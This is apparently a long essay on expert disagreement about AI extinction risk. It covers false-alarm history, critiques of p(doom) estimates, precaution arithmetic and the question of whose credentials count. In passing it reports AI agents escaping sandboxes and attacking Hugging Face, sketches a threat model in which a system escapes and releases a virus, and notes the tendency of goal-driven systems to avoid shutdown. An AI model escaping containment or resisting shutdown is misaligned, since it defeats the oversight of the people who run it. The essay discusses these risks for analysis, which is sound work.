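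Deep Blue is an awkward example for Ball, because it won without being aware of anything. Hinton could be wrong about consciousness and still be right that machines may become hard to control. If, as critics of the press say, journalists are too easily impressed by people who build AI, a listener should give less weight to those people's testimony, including LeCun's. But that isn't evidence about the size of the risk, and a listener who dismisses the warnings still has to explain why worried experts outside the companies, such as Bengio, are mistaken.

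After defending Coxon against false claims about his career, Marcus applied the criticism more precisely by separating what Coxon could testify to, the thinking inside two companies, from what was speculation or outside his expertise. An interviewer could similarly ask LeCun which of his claims come from building AI systems and which are guesses about society.

Ball also objects to how people describe incidents. Reporters wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", and Amodei discussed the agents as a natural phenomenon, like a virus. In an outside report on the attack, investigators wrote of agents with workstreams, coordinators and recruiters, as if they worked in an office. Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at Nottingham University, noticed that the investigators never described the corporations as having norms and ethics of their own. Ball and Nerlich are right to insist on who was responsible,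 but a system can do enormous damage even when the company that let it loose is entirely to blame.

### Earlier alarms

People have often feared new technologies and turned out to be wrong. Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, adds two examples to his story about the printing press: newspapers reported that radio would keep children up at "the jazz rate forever", and television was going to rot people's brains. Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* also lists fears that railways would cause mental breakdowns and that bicycles would make women infertile.

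Hardly anyone predicted that bicycles would end the human race, so these cases reveal little about people who do predict extinction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers closer matches in predictions of catastrophe from nuclear war, toxic pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming. Civilisation has survived all of these threats so far, and the writer suggests that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. But the writer grants that people should evaluate each prediction on its own reasoning, apart from the trend.

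The clearest failure is Paul Ehrlich's. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and harvests grew faster than the population as farmers planted better varieties of wheat and rice. Townhall's *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026) places the AI warnings in a series of political panics that starts with Ehrlich. Like some of the people now warning about AI, he was an eminent scientist with a large audience and a plausible explanation of how the disaster would happen. But he was an expert on butterflies, he underrated what plant breeders were already achieving, and he presented the famines as certain. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance hasn't failed in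 the same way if it doesn't happen.

Ozone depletion is the opposite case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. The layer is now slowly recovering. The worst damage never happened, but we know the warning was sound because scientists measured the damage that did occur and traced it to the gases.

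The year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) is harder to classify. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little of importance failed on 1 January. Engineers who did the work say the repairs prevented the failures. Doubters reply that Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less, came through almost as easily. But those countries may have relied less on old software, and they could use repairs that others had paid for. Prasad asks whether AI will turn out to be another Y2K. If it does, people may still be arguing decades later about whether the precautions were necessary.

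The success rate of past alarms depends on which ones are counted and how. Suppose someone lists six: radio, television, Ehrlich's famines, ozone, Y2K and nuclear war. If she counts an alarm as false whenever the predicted disaster didn't happen, all six were false and the success rate is 0%. If she drops Y2K and nuclear war because we can't tell how great the danger was, and counts ozone as correct, the rate is 25%. If she keeps only warnings from scientists who had published a mechanism within their own field for others to test, ozone may be the only one left, which would make the rate 100%. Her choice depends on which cases she thinks are like AI, but whether AI is more like ozone or television is what she wanted to find out.

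Some lists of false alarms include dangers that haven't gone away. The writer in The American Conservative cites the fears of nuclear war and climate change he lived through as reasons for doubt. But the missiles still exist and the climate is still warming. The risk of nuclear war may have been considerable during the Cold War, even though he survived it.

Even a list made up entirely of failed warnings is weak evidence against a modest estimate of risk. If each of the six predicted disasters had an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance that none would happen was 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Six failures are therefore only about twice as likely if such warnings never come true as they are if one in ten does. It would take 22 comparable failures to make the ratio ten to one.

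Lind (2026) compares warnings about AI to Covid in his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, and warns in the subtitle that rushed regulation is bad regulation. Covid is a strange example of a false alarm, since it killed millions of people and epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, but critics who bring it up are usually objecting to the response. Bate argues that authorities with incomplete data chose drastic measures based on worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes, and he expects them to do the same with AI.

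Lind thinks existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with AI, because it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce or defence and there is no "one" AI to regulate. That approach would work reasonably well for a faulty medical product, whose maker a court can punish, but badly for a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Bate and Lind are arguing about what governments should do, so a listener could accept everything they say about bad regulation and still believe the risk is 10%.

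Richard Clarke, once the White House's counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy looked for a more systematic way to tell sound warners from false ones. In *Warnings* (2017), they studied disasters in which people had ignored an expert's warning, including the flooding of New Orleans, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They called these experts Cassandras, after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed, and turned the cases' shared features into a checklist, the "Cassandra coefficient". It covers the warning, the people who could act on it, the person who gives it and the critics. A case looks more like those in the book if, for example, nothing similar has happened before, nobody is clearly responsible for the problem, the warner is a proven expert who reasons from data, and the critics dismiss the claim without answering the evidence.

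Clarke and Eddy then turned to people whose warnings nobody could yet verify, and their chapter on AI is about Yudkowsky. He fits parts of the checklist well, because superintelligence had no precedent, the idea sounded outlandish, and no agency was responsible for it. He fits the criteria for expertise and data less well, since he taught himself and relied mainly on theoretical arguments. Hinton and Bengio fit the expertise criterion much better, but they have no data on superintelligence either.

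Clarke and Eddy's method has the opposite fault to Bremmer's list, because they built it from warnings that came true and can't tell how many mistaken people have the same features. Many cranks make outlandish claims that officials ignore. A feature is informative only if people who turn out to be right have it more often than people who turn out to be wrong. Expertise and good data very likely pass that test, while a lack of official attention probably doesn't. Today's AI warners also can't claim to be ignored, since presidents and legislators answer them in public.

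### Public attention and present harms

Many sceptics think that extinction talk is itself harmful. Marcus argues that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies has made things worse while AI is already hurting people. Richard Seymour makes the same accusation in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Ball would rather discuss fraud, deepfakes, stolen copyright and AI-generated child pornography. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that if people build regulation "around a future fantasy", they will give up on governing the technology they already have.

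Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

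These results are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing extinction makes them worry less about fraud. They don't settle Stilgoe's claim, which is about regulators. Participants could say they were worried about everything without giving anything up, whereas a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for deepfakes. The experiments also didn't test what happens after months of dramatic coverage, what editors leave out to make room for it, or whether worried people behave differently.

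Recent political events give each side some evidence. Science and Culture Today reports two developments that Marcus welcomed during the September uproar. Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from Altman about OpenAI's security lapses, and the legal group Protect Democracy sued the federal government for more openness about how it evaluates AI. The alarm about extinction didn't prevent either of them, though the Hugging Face attack might have prompted Blumenthal's letter even without that alarm. But in a post that Lind quotes, Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, worried that talk of new legal regimes could distract people from existing laws. A better test would compare how legislators and newsrooms divided their time before and after September.

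### Prudence without panic

*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October 2026 Bloomberg editorial published in The Korea Times, is moderately sceptical of the warnings. The editors accept that AI is advancing quickly, that even unlikely risks deserve serious attention and that models will cause further havoc. But they see no expert consensus behind the predictions of extinction, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and Stanford's *AI Index*. They attribute the recent incidents mainly to poor oversight and engineering, and note that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests.

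The editors are right that there is no consensus, but they overstate how much this favours the sceptics. People who warn about AI risk can cite the same *International AI Safety Report* to show that experts haven't ruled out a loss of control. The editors also write that numerous technical analyses have found extinction threats "all but implausible". That would be a much stronger point than a lack of consensus, but they don't name any of the analyses.

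Their recommendations overlap a good deal with those of the people giving the warnings. They ask Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially, to clarify who is liable when a model harms outsiders, and to pay for alignment research and government testing. They also support independent evaluators, as Amodei does. They disagree with him about the pace of development, because they think progress requires accepting some harm and some steps with unknown results. That is reasonable when people can repair the damage, but Amodei and Hinton fear an accident that would be irreparable.

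## The case that no one can put a number on the risk

Some commentators think no one has the kind of knowledge that would justify putting a probability on extinction from AI. Hubinger puts the chance above 10% and LeCun has no concerns about it at all, but these commentators think it is a mistake to ask which of them to believe, because comparing experts' credentials won't produce the missing knowledge.

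The fullest case that no one can put a number on the risk is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It appeared in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, since renamed AI as Normal Technology. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They think people forget to ask for it with AI because most percentages they see come from a tested method, and a guess looks more respectable when it is written as a percentage too.

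They object to governments basing policy on forecasts of AI risk, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise, because governments owe people a justification for limiting their freedom. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would cost some companies far more than others, and a forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk would be a poor justification to give the companies that lost the most.

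### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to persuade a doubter in only three ways: by counting past cases, by reasoning from a theory, or by asking him to trust her judgement.

Insurers price a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to match with past cases. No country had left the euro by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these reveals whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control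 of it. They admit that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so their argument shows that past cases are a very poor guide, not that they are worthless.

Theory works well for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. But asteroid impacts depend only on physics, while AI risk also depends on companies, governments and machines that don't exist yet, and nobody has a comparable theory of those. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions tenuous, and the method doesn't address loss of control.

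A reader who commented on the essay added that scientists can work out the chance of an impact if nobody acts, then ask what a defence would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. A p(doom) therefore combines a guess about machines with a guess about what people will do. Christiano at least separated the two when he gave roughly even odds for a world in which developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

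That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in a large forecasting tournament had given, and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. Participants suggested that AI might persuade its operators to give up control, that it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Training can make people better at weighing evidence, but it can't help much when they have so little.

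Hinton and Christiano could accept most of this argument, since neither presents his figure as a measurement.

### Could a good record rescue the guess?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record is a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk, though people often rely on track records for judgements they can't check. If someone with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe her, because skill at predicting elections doesn't suggest she understands aliens. They also argue that exaggerating rare dangers barely lowers a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring methods.

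To show this they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the real chance is one in a million. F is clearly better, but only about one question in a hundred separates them, and luck on all the others swamps the difference. If ε is G's lowest probability, the number of forecasts a checker needs to be 95% sure that F will outscore G grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy:

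1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it grows as 1/ε⁶ and comes to about a trillion.

These figures depend heavily on how the checker runs the test. She could look only at events that G called 1% likely, rather than at the overall scores. If G's 1% were right and the events were independent, the chance that none of 300 happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred forecasts could therefore reveal that someone grossly inflates rare everyday risks. But they wouldn't show whether that person also inflates the risk of extinction from AI, so the point about elections and aliens is a stronger objection than the arithmetic.

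Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the guesses tend to be too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and leave them out, because they think anyone who wants to use a high estimate to restrict freedom has to defend it. A government should meet that demand, but someone who only wants to know how large the risk is has to consider errors in both directions.

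### Since the attack on Hugging Face

The events of 2026 didn't change their minds about the risk estimates. That autumn they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new preface calling current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They like numerical forecasts on most other subjects, and Narayanan even advises a panel that makes such forecasts about AI.

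They did revise other views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September, they admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Both are reasons to worry more, but neither puts a number on the risk, so both are consistent with the essay.

Some of what they write about the warnings is harder to reconcile with this argument. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* they complain that few people have considered whether the warnings might be sincere but "simply wrong". That follows from their argument if they mean that the percentages have no basis, but if they mean that the danger is small, they are claiming knowledge they say no one has. The 2024 essay has the same weakness, because in it they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary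 and likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on AI Snake Oil that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident about this either.

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz took a similar position in his newsletter, Big Technology, in September 2026. He rejected the only two opinions he thought were getting through to the public, that AI has a good chance of killing us all and that the warnings are marketing. He called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and told readers not to mistake the lab employees' confidence for knowledge. But he wrote that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly hold these fears, and that it would be unwise to discount them completely after the attack on Hugging Face.

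But advising people not to discount a danger implies a rough estimate of how likely it is. Nobody gives that advice about an alien landing, so Kantrowitz evidently thinks an AI disaster is likely enough to matter. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr relayed in Greek, gave a rough estimate more openly. Its best answer to whether AI will kill us all was that nobody knows, and its second best was "probably not", though with worryingly high odds that it will.

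### Policy as a bet

Katja Grace, who leads a large recurring survey of AI researchers, thinks such guesses are unavoidable. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she argues that policy decisions are already big bets on guesses about the future. Whether a government rushes a technology or carefully regulates it, it is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, even if no one writes down a number. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would often rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. She calls the survey guesses rough estimates, and thinks that urgent study of the problem is often a better response than acting on the exact figures.

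Grace is right that a government still takes a risk when it declines to estimate the odds. If ministers leave AI companies alone, they expose everyone to whatever risk exists, and they owe those people a justification as much as they owe the companies one. Her preference for many guesses over one is weaker, because if most researchers are biased in the same direction, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, the average of their guesses will be biased too.

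### When the number matters

Some decisions need much less precision than others. Take a precaution that costs 0.5% of the loss it guards against and halves the chance of that loss. If the loss is $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, the precaution costs $500 billion. It pays if it reduces the expected loss by more than that, where p is the probability of the loss:

½ × p × $100 trillion > $500 billion, so p > 1%

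Someone who puts the probability at 0.4% would reject the precaution, because it costs $500 billion and would save an expected $200 billion. Someone who puts it at 10% would accept it, because the expected saving is $5 trillion, ten times the cost. Neither estimate has to be exact, since the first person would still reject the precaution at 0.04% and the second would still accept it at 2%.

A woman who thinks the evidence supports nothing more exact than "between 0.4% and 10%" can't tell from the calculation whether to buy the precaution, because it is a waste of money at one end of her range and a bargain at the other. She could still decide about much cheaper or more expensive measures. She should buy the precaution if it cost 0.005% of the loss, because it would then pay at any risk above 0.01%, and refuse it if it cost 20%, because it would then pay only above 40%.

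The result also depends on how well the precaution works, which is another guess. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise from 1% to 5%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make extinction more likely, no probability of extinction would be high enough to justify them.

Some philosophers think a range is the honest way to describe a belief when the evidence is this thin. Adam Elga objected in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that ranges can lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone is offered two bets on the same claim, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. But a person who puts the claim's probability at 10% to 80% has no decisive reason to take either bet, and may refuse both.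 She can avoid this by considering the bets together, but governments seldom see all their choices at once.

She could also weight each probability in her range. Bates did something similar in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, with uncertainties that spanned several orders of magnitude. He got an average risk of catastrophe of about 1.6%, but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty is that wide. If she gives equal weight to 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the middle value is 0.1% but the average is about 2.2%, nearly all of it from the 10%. To get the best expected result, she should use the average and buy the precaution, even though four of her five values are too low to favour it. But the weights are guesses too, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask where she got them.

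### Precaution and resilience

Without weights, she needs another rule. Under the precautionary rule, she compares her options at the worst probability in her range and chooses whichever does best there. At 10%, doing nothing has an expected loss of $10 trillion, and the precaution reduces the total to $5.5 trillion, including its own cost, so she buys it. Hinton's reasoning is similar. "We don't know what's going to happen. We should obviously be cautious," he said on the BBC, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

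This rule gives enormous power to whoever makes the highest estimate. If she included Yampolskiy's 99.99%, she would have to accept almost any sacrifice. The rule also fails when the precaution could itself lead to disaster. Trump fears that slowing down would hand the lead to China. If that could also end in disaster, the rule counts against slowing down as well as against carrying on. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong precautionary rules in *Laws of Fear* (2005).

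Resilience means choosing measures that limit the damage from many causes and would be worth having even if AI posed no risk of extinction, so it doesn't depend on the highest estimates of that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach, which they developed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They discuss pandemics in their big-tent essay. In a 2019 report, a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The group estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries.

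At $2 per person, the world would have spent about $15 billion a year to guard against a loss of more than $4 trillion. If that spending halved the damage, it would pay for itself as long as the yearly chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.7%, even without counting the lives saved. The pandemics of 1918 and 2020 suggest that the chance is at least that high, and the same preparations would help against a virus designed with AI. Governments still neglected most of the advice that at least 11 expert panels gave them after 2009, so they can fail to fund a measure even when its benefits clearly exceed its cost.

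Choosing such measures requires a close look at how a disaster would happen. Two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom recommend this approach for AI in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They expect new risks to closely resemble old ones and to have readily available remedies. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. They note that a 2025 RAND Corporation study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions.

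Resilience offers the least protection against the outcome that warners fear most, which is people losing control for good. Backups and stockpiles mainly help a society that survives a shock and runs its own recovery. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, rejects labeling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority. Englander asked for less, agreeing that policies should help even if the risk is negligible but adding that they should also help if it is high. Requiring companies to report incidents like the July attack would probably do both, but a ban on superintelligence would help only if the risk is high.

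## Which credentials bear on AI risk

Estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone requires knowing about much more than AI. In one common story, a system escapes from its makers, gets a virus manufactured and releases it before anyone can stop it. Judging how likely that is would require answers to at least six questions, from different people.

| Question | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|
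| Will training produce a system that is capable enough? | Researchers who train large models |
| Would it pursue goals that nobody intended? | Researchers who study how models misbehave |
| Could it break out and stay out? | Computer-security specialists |
| Could it obtain a virus that kills everyone? | Virologists and biosecurity specialists |
| Would companies and governments fail to stop it? | People who study institutions and past accidents |
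| What probability do the answers add up to? | Forecasters |

No one has all of this knowledge. Christiano has more of it than most people, because he has developed training methods, studied misbehaviour and run safety work for a government, but he isn't a virologist.

The gaps matter because errors multiply. Suppose a machine-learning researcher thinks each of the first five things has a 50% chance of going badly, given that the earlier ones have. The chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a virologist could show him that the figure for the virus should be 5%, his answer would drop to 0.3%, and a lifetime of work on neural networks would have done nothing to protect him from the mistake. A sceptic can go just as wrong in the other direction by knowing a great deal about language models and assuming that a company would notice an escape in time. (Other routes to disaster don't involve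 a virus at all, so 0.3% wouldn't be the total risk either.)

### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work competently with the people who do it but not to do it oneself.

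Harry Collins, who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their physics, tested whether he could pass as one of them. One of these physicists put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist. Nine more read the anonymous answers, knowing that Collins had written one set. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and the other two picked him as the real physicist. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that people acquire expertise by spending time inside an expert community, and that interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field fluently without practising it, becomes outdated unless they keep up the contact.

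Formal qualifications are a poor guide to either kind. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, government scientists badly underestimated how long radioactive caesium would contaminate sheep on the Cumbrian hills, partly because they relied on studies of a different type of soil. They also ignored the farmers, who had no scientific training but knew how sheep graze and what happens when they are penned up. Collins and Evans re-examined this case and counted the farmers as experts.

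An outsider can ask whether a speaker has done the work in question, or regularly talks with people who do, and how recently. Recency is important in AI because a professor who stopped following language models in 2020 might still know the mathematics very well but have little idea what the systems can do now.

### Trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) describes experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat diseases and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the claim and found no such benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

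Ballantyne thinks an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Some questions, which he calls "hybridized", need evidence or skills from several fields. Finding out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. He thinks anyone who confidently answers a hybridized question from within a single field is probably trespassing. The risk of extinction from AI is clearly such a question, so almost everyone with a firm opinion about it is a trespasser, whichever side they are on.

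An expert who trespasses on another field can defend herself by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that her own field's evidence settles the matter, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences are occasionally sound but usually aren't available. Skills do carry over between similar tasks. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys fired at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. But forecasting what parliaments will do isn't much like training a neural network, so skill at one may not carry over to the other.

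Experts can also avoid making claims outside their field by stating the other field's part of the answer as a condition. A computer scientist who says "if governments let companies race, I doubt the companies will control what they build" is making a claim about computer science.

Hinton helped invent the methods behind today's AI, so he is well within his field when he discusses what neural networks might learn to do. He has much less expertise in how AI will affect society. In 2024 he told the BBC that he had advised people in Downing Street that a universal basic income was a good idea, because AI would take many jobs. He may be right, but he hasn't studied basic incomes, as some economists have. He also often says that a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Listeners can assess that argument as well as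 he can. They might object that politicians controlled the physicists who built the atomic bomb, though he could fairly reply that the gap in intelligence there was tiny.

LeCun deserves an equal hearing when he says that language models don't understand the physical world. But his claim that engineers will make later systems safer than jet aircraft is a forecast of how companies and regulators will behave, and his claim that incidents like the July attack are totally preventable is about computer security. Running a large research laboratory at Meta must have taught him something about companies, but Hinton spent ten years at Google and came to the opposite conclusion.

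The relevance of linguists' credentials is harder to judge. Bender is a computational linguist, so how language models handle words is within her field. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which she wrote with Alexander Koller, argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. Even if that is right, a system may not need meaning in that sense to break into a computer. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors went further outside their expertise in a 2023 essay for the New York Times. They suggested that a program such as ChatGPT might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Chomsky knew as much as anyone about why that sentence is difficult, but anyone with access to ChatGPT could check in a minute how it would interpret the sentence. Readers who tried it reported that ChatGPT understood it.

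Yudkowsky has no degree. He has worked on superintelligence since 2000, when he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has done as much as anyone to develop the theory of how a superintelligent system's goals could go wrong, and the standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, cites him. By Collins and Evans's standard, his lack of a degree hardly matters, because he has contributed to that theory and has long argued about it with AI researchers. But he hasn't trained large models, so his claims about what training will produce depend on other people's work, and he has no more experience of virology or government than Hinton or LeCun.

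Sceptics may doubt that Yudkowsky's theory is a field of knowledge. Ballantyne admits that he dismisses astrologers without having their skills, because he doesn't think those skills lead to the truth. A sceptic could say the same about the theory of superintelligence. But Ballantyne warns that it is much easier to call someone else's field worthless than to tell reliably whether it is. The economist Noah Smith worries instead about who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* on his blog, Noahpinion. If alignment theorists could disqualify everyone who hadn't read their literature, they would rarely lose an argument.

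Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient than Ballantyne. They think people with relevant skills and evidence can justifiably speak outside their field more often than most philosophers allow, as long as they know how and to whom to defer. A non-expert listener can look for signs of this, such as whether LeCun takes security specialists seriously when they disagree with him, or whether Yudkowsky does the same with people who train models.

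### Counting citations

Citation counts seem to avoid these judgements, because a computer can add them up. The best-known attempt to use them, *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010), covered 1,372 researchers named in public documents. The team classed 903 as convinced that humans had caused much of the recent warming, because they had worked on the 2007 report of the UN's climate panel or signed statements supporting its view. The team classed 472 as unconvinced, because they had signed statements of doubt. Three people were in both groups. The team then used Google Scholar to count everyone's climate papers and citations.

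Of the researchers with the most climate papers, only one of the top 50 and 2.5% of the top 200 were unconvinced. The 50 most prolific convinced researchers had written an average of 408 climate papers each, compared with 89 for the 50 most prolific unconvinced researchers. About 80% of the unconvinced had published fewer than 20 climate papers. William Anderegg told Scientific American's *Experto Crede* that a physicist or geologist isn't a climate scientist, just as a cardiologist doesn't prescribe chemotherapy.

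Critics objected to almost every step of the study. Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff objected to grouping very different doubters under one label, and Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) defended the classification as objective in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*. Others said that the team had ignored scientists who sign nothing, or that journals keep doubters' publication counts low by rejecting their papers. The team replied on the blog RealClimate, in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change – Responses to Comments* (2010), that two surveys that asked scientists directly had found similar agreement, and that nobody had produced data showing that journals suppressed doubters. They added that 30% of a sample of doubters had no documented doctorate in a natural science, compared with about 5% of mainstream climate scientists.

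A reader of that post made the better statistical point that comparing each group's top 50 favors the larger group, even if both are equally good. The top 50 of 903 people are the top 5.5%, while the top 50 of 472 are the top 10.6%. He suggested using the top 50 from a random sample of 472 convinced researchers instead. That would have narrowed the gap, but probably not by much, because one average was more than four times the other.

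The climate scientists Gavin and Eric (2010) raised a more general difficulty on the same blog. Researchers often use indirect data to measure a consensus they haven't clearly defined, and the data may not fit it. This problem is much worse for AI risk. An *Addendum* to a similar climate study explains that the researchers searched for papers using phrases such as "climate change" and "global warming", and that an accomplished meteorologist might get no credit for work outside the search. No search phrase works as well for AI, and the choice of phrase largely determines which side appears to have more expert support. "Machine learning" finds people who may never have studied the danger, while "existential risk" mostly finds people who took the danger seriously enough to write about it.

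Citations also measure different things in climate science and AI. Climate scientists are cited for studying the warming that is in dispute, while LeCun is cited mostly for getting computers to recognise images and Hinton mostly for finding ways to train neural networks. Neither man has measured the risk of people losing control of a superintelligence.

In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, the blogger MacDonald used citation counts to compare experts on AI risk. He took ten AI experts who had answered the title question on the website Metafact. Eight thought the threat unlikely or extremely unlikely, one thought it likely, and one, Yampolskiy, thought it near certain. MacDonald looked up each person's h-index, the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each. He then added two people who hadn't answered, putting LeCun (h-index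 140) with the sceptics and Yudkowsky (13) with the warners. He concluded that experts who know the research far better than Yudkowsky reject his view.

The sceptics have the higher average h-index only because MacDonald added LeCun to their side and Yudkowsky to the warners'. Among the ten people who answered, the sceptics' average is about 28 and the warners' is 30.5. With LeCun and Yudkowsky included, the averages become 41 and 25. If MacDonald had added Hinton and Bengio to the warners, the warners' average would easily have been higher, since both have more citations than LeCun.

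The answers are more informative than the scores. Yingxu Wang, who had the highest h-index of the ten, argued that AI systems run on top of operating systems that the machines may not access or modify. This claim about computer security looks far too confident now that OpenAI's agents have got out of their sandboxes. Scott Fahlman said the existential threat he worried about most was gene editing, which isn't his field, and then called it ironic that one of AI's most visible critics was a physicist.

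### Do the unworried know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested knowledge more directly by asking AI experts which ideas they had come across. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some of his own contacts, and received 111 replies. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study. The nine average scores he reports for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered those questions.

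About 78% of the respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in Field's detailed results). People who warn about AI risk could easily make too much of this, because 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, and many of the sceptics in the press hold roughly that position.

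Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with almost any goal will tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in his results 21% knew it well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard the name.

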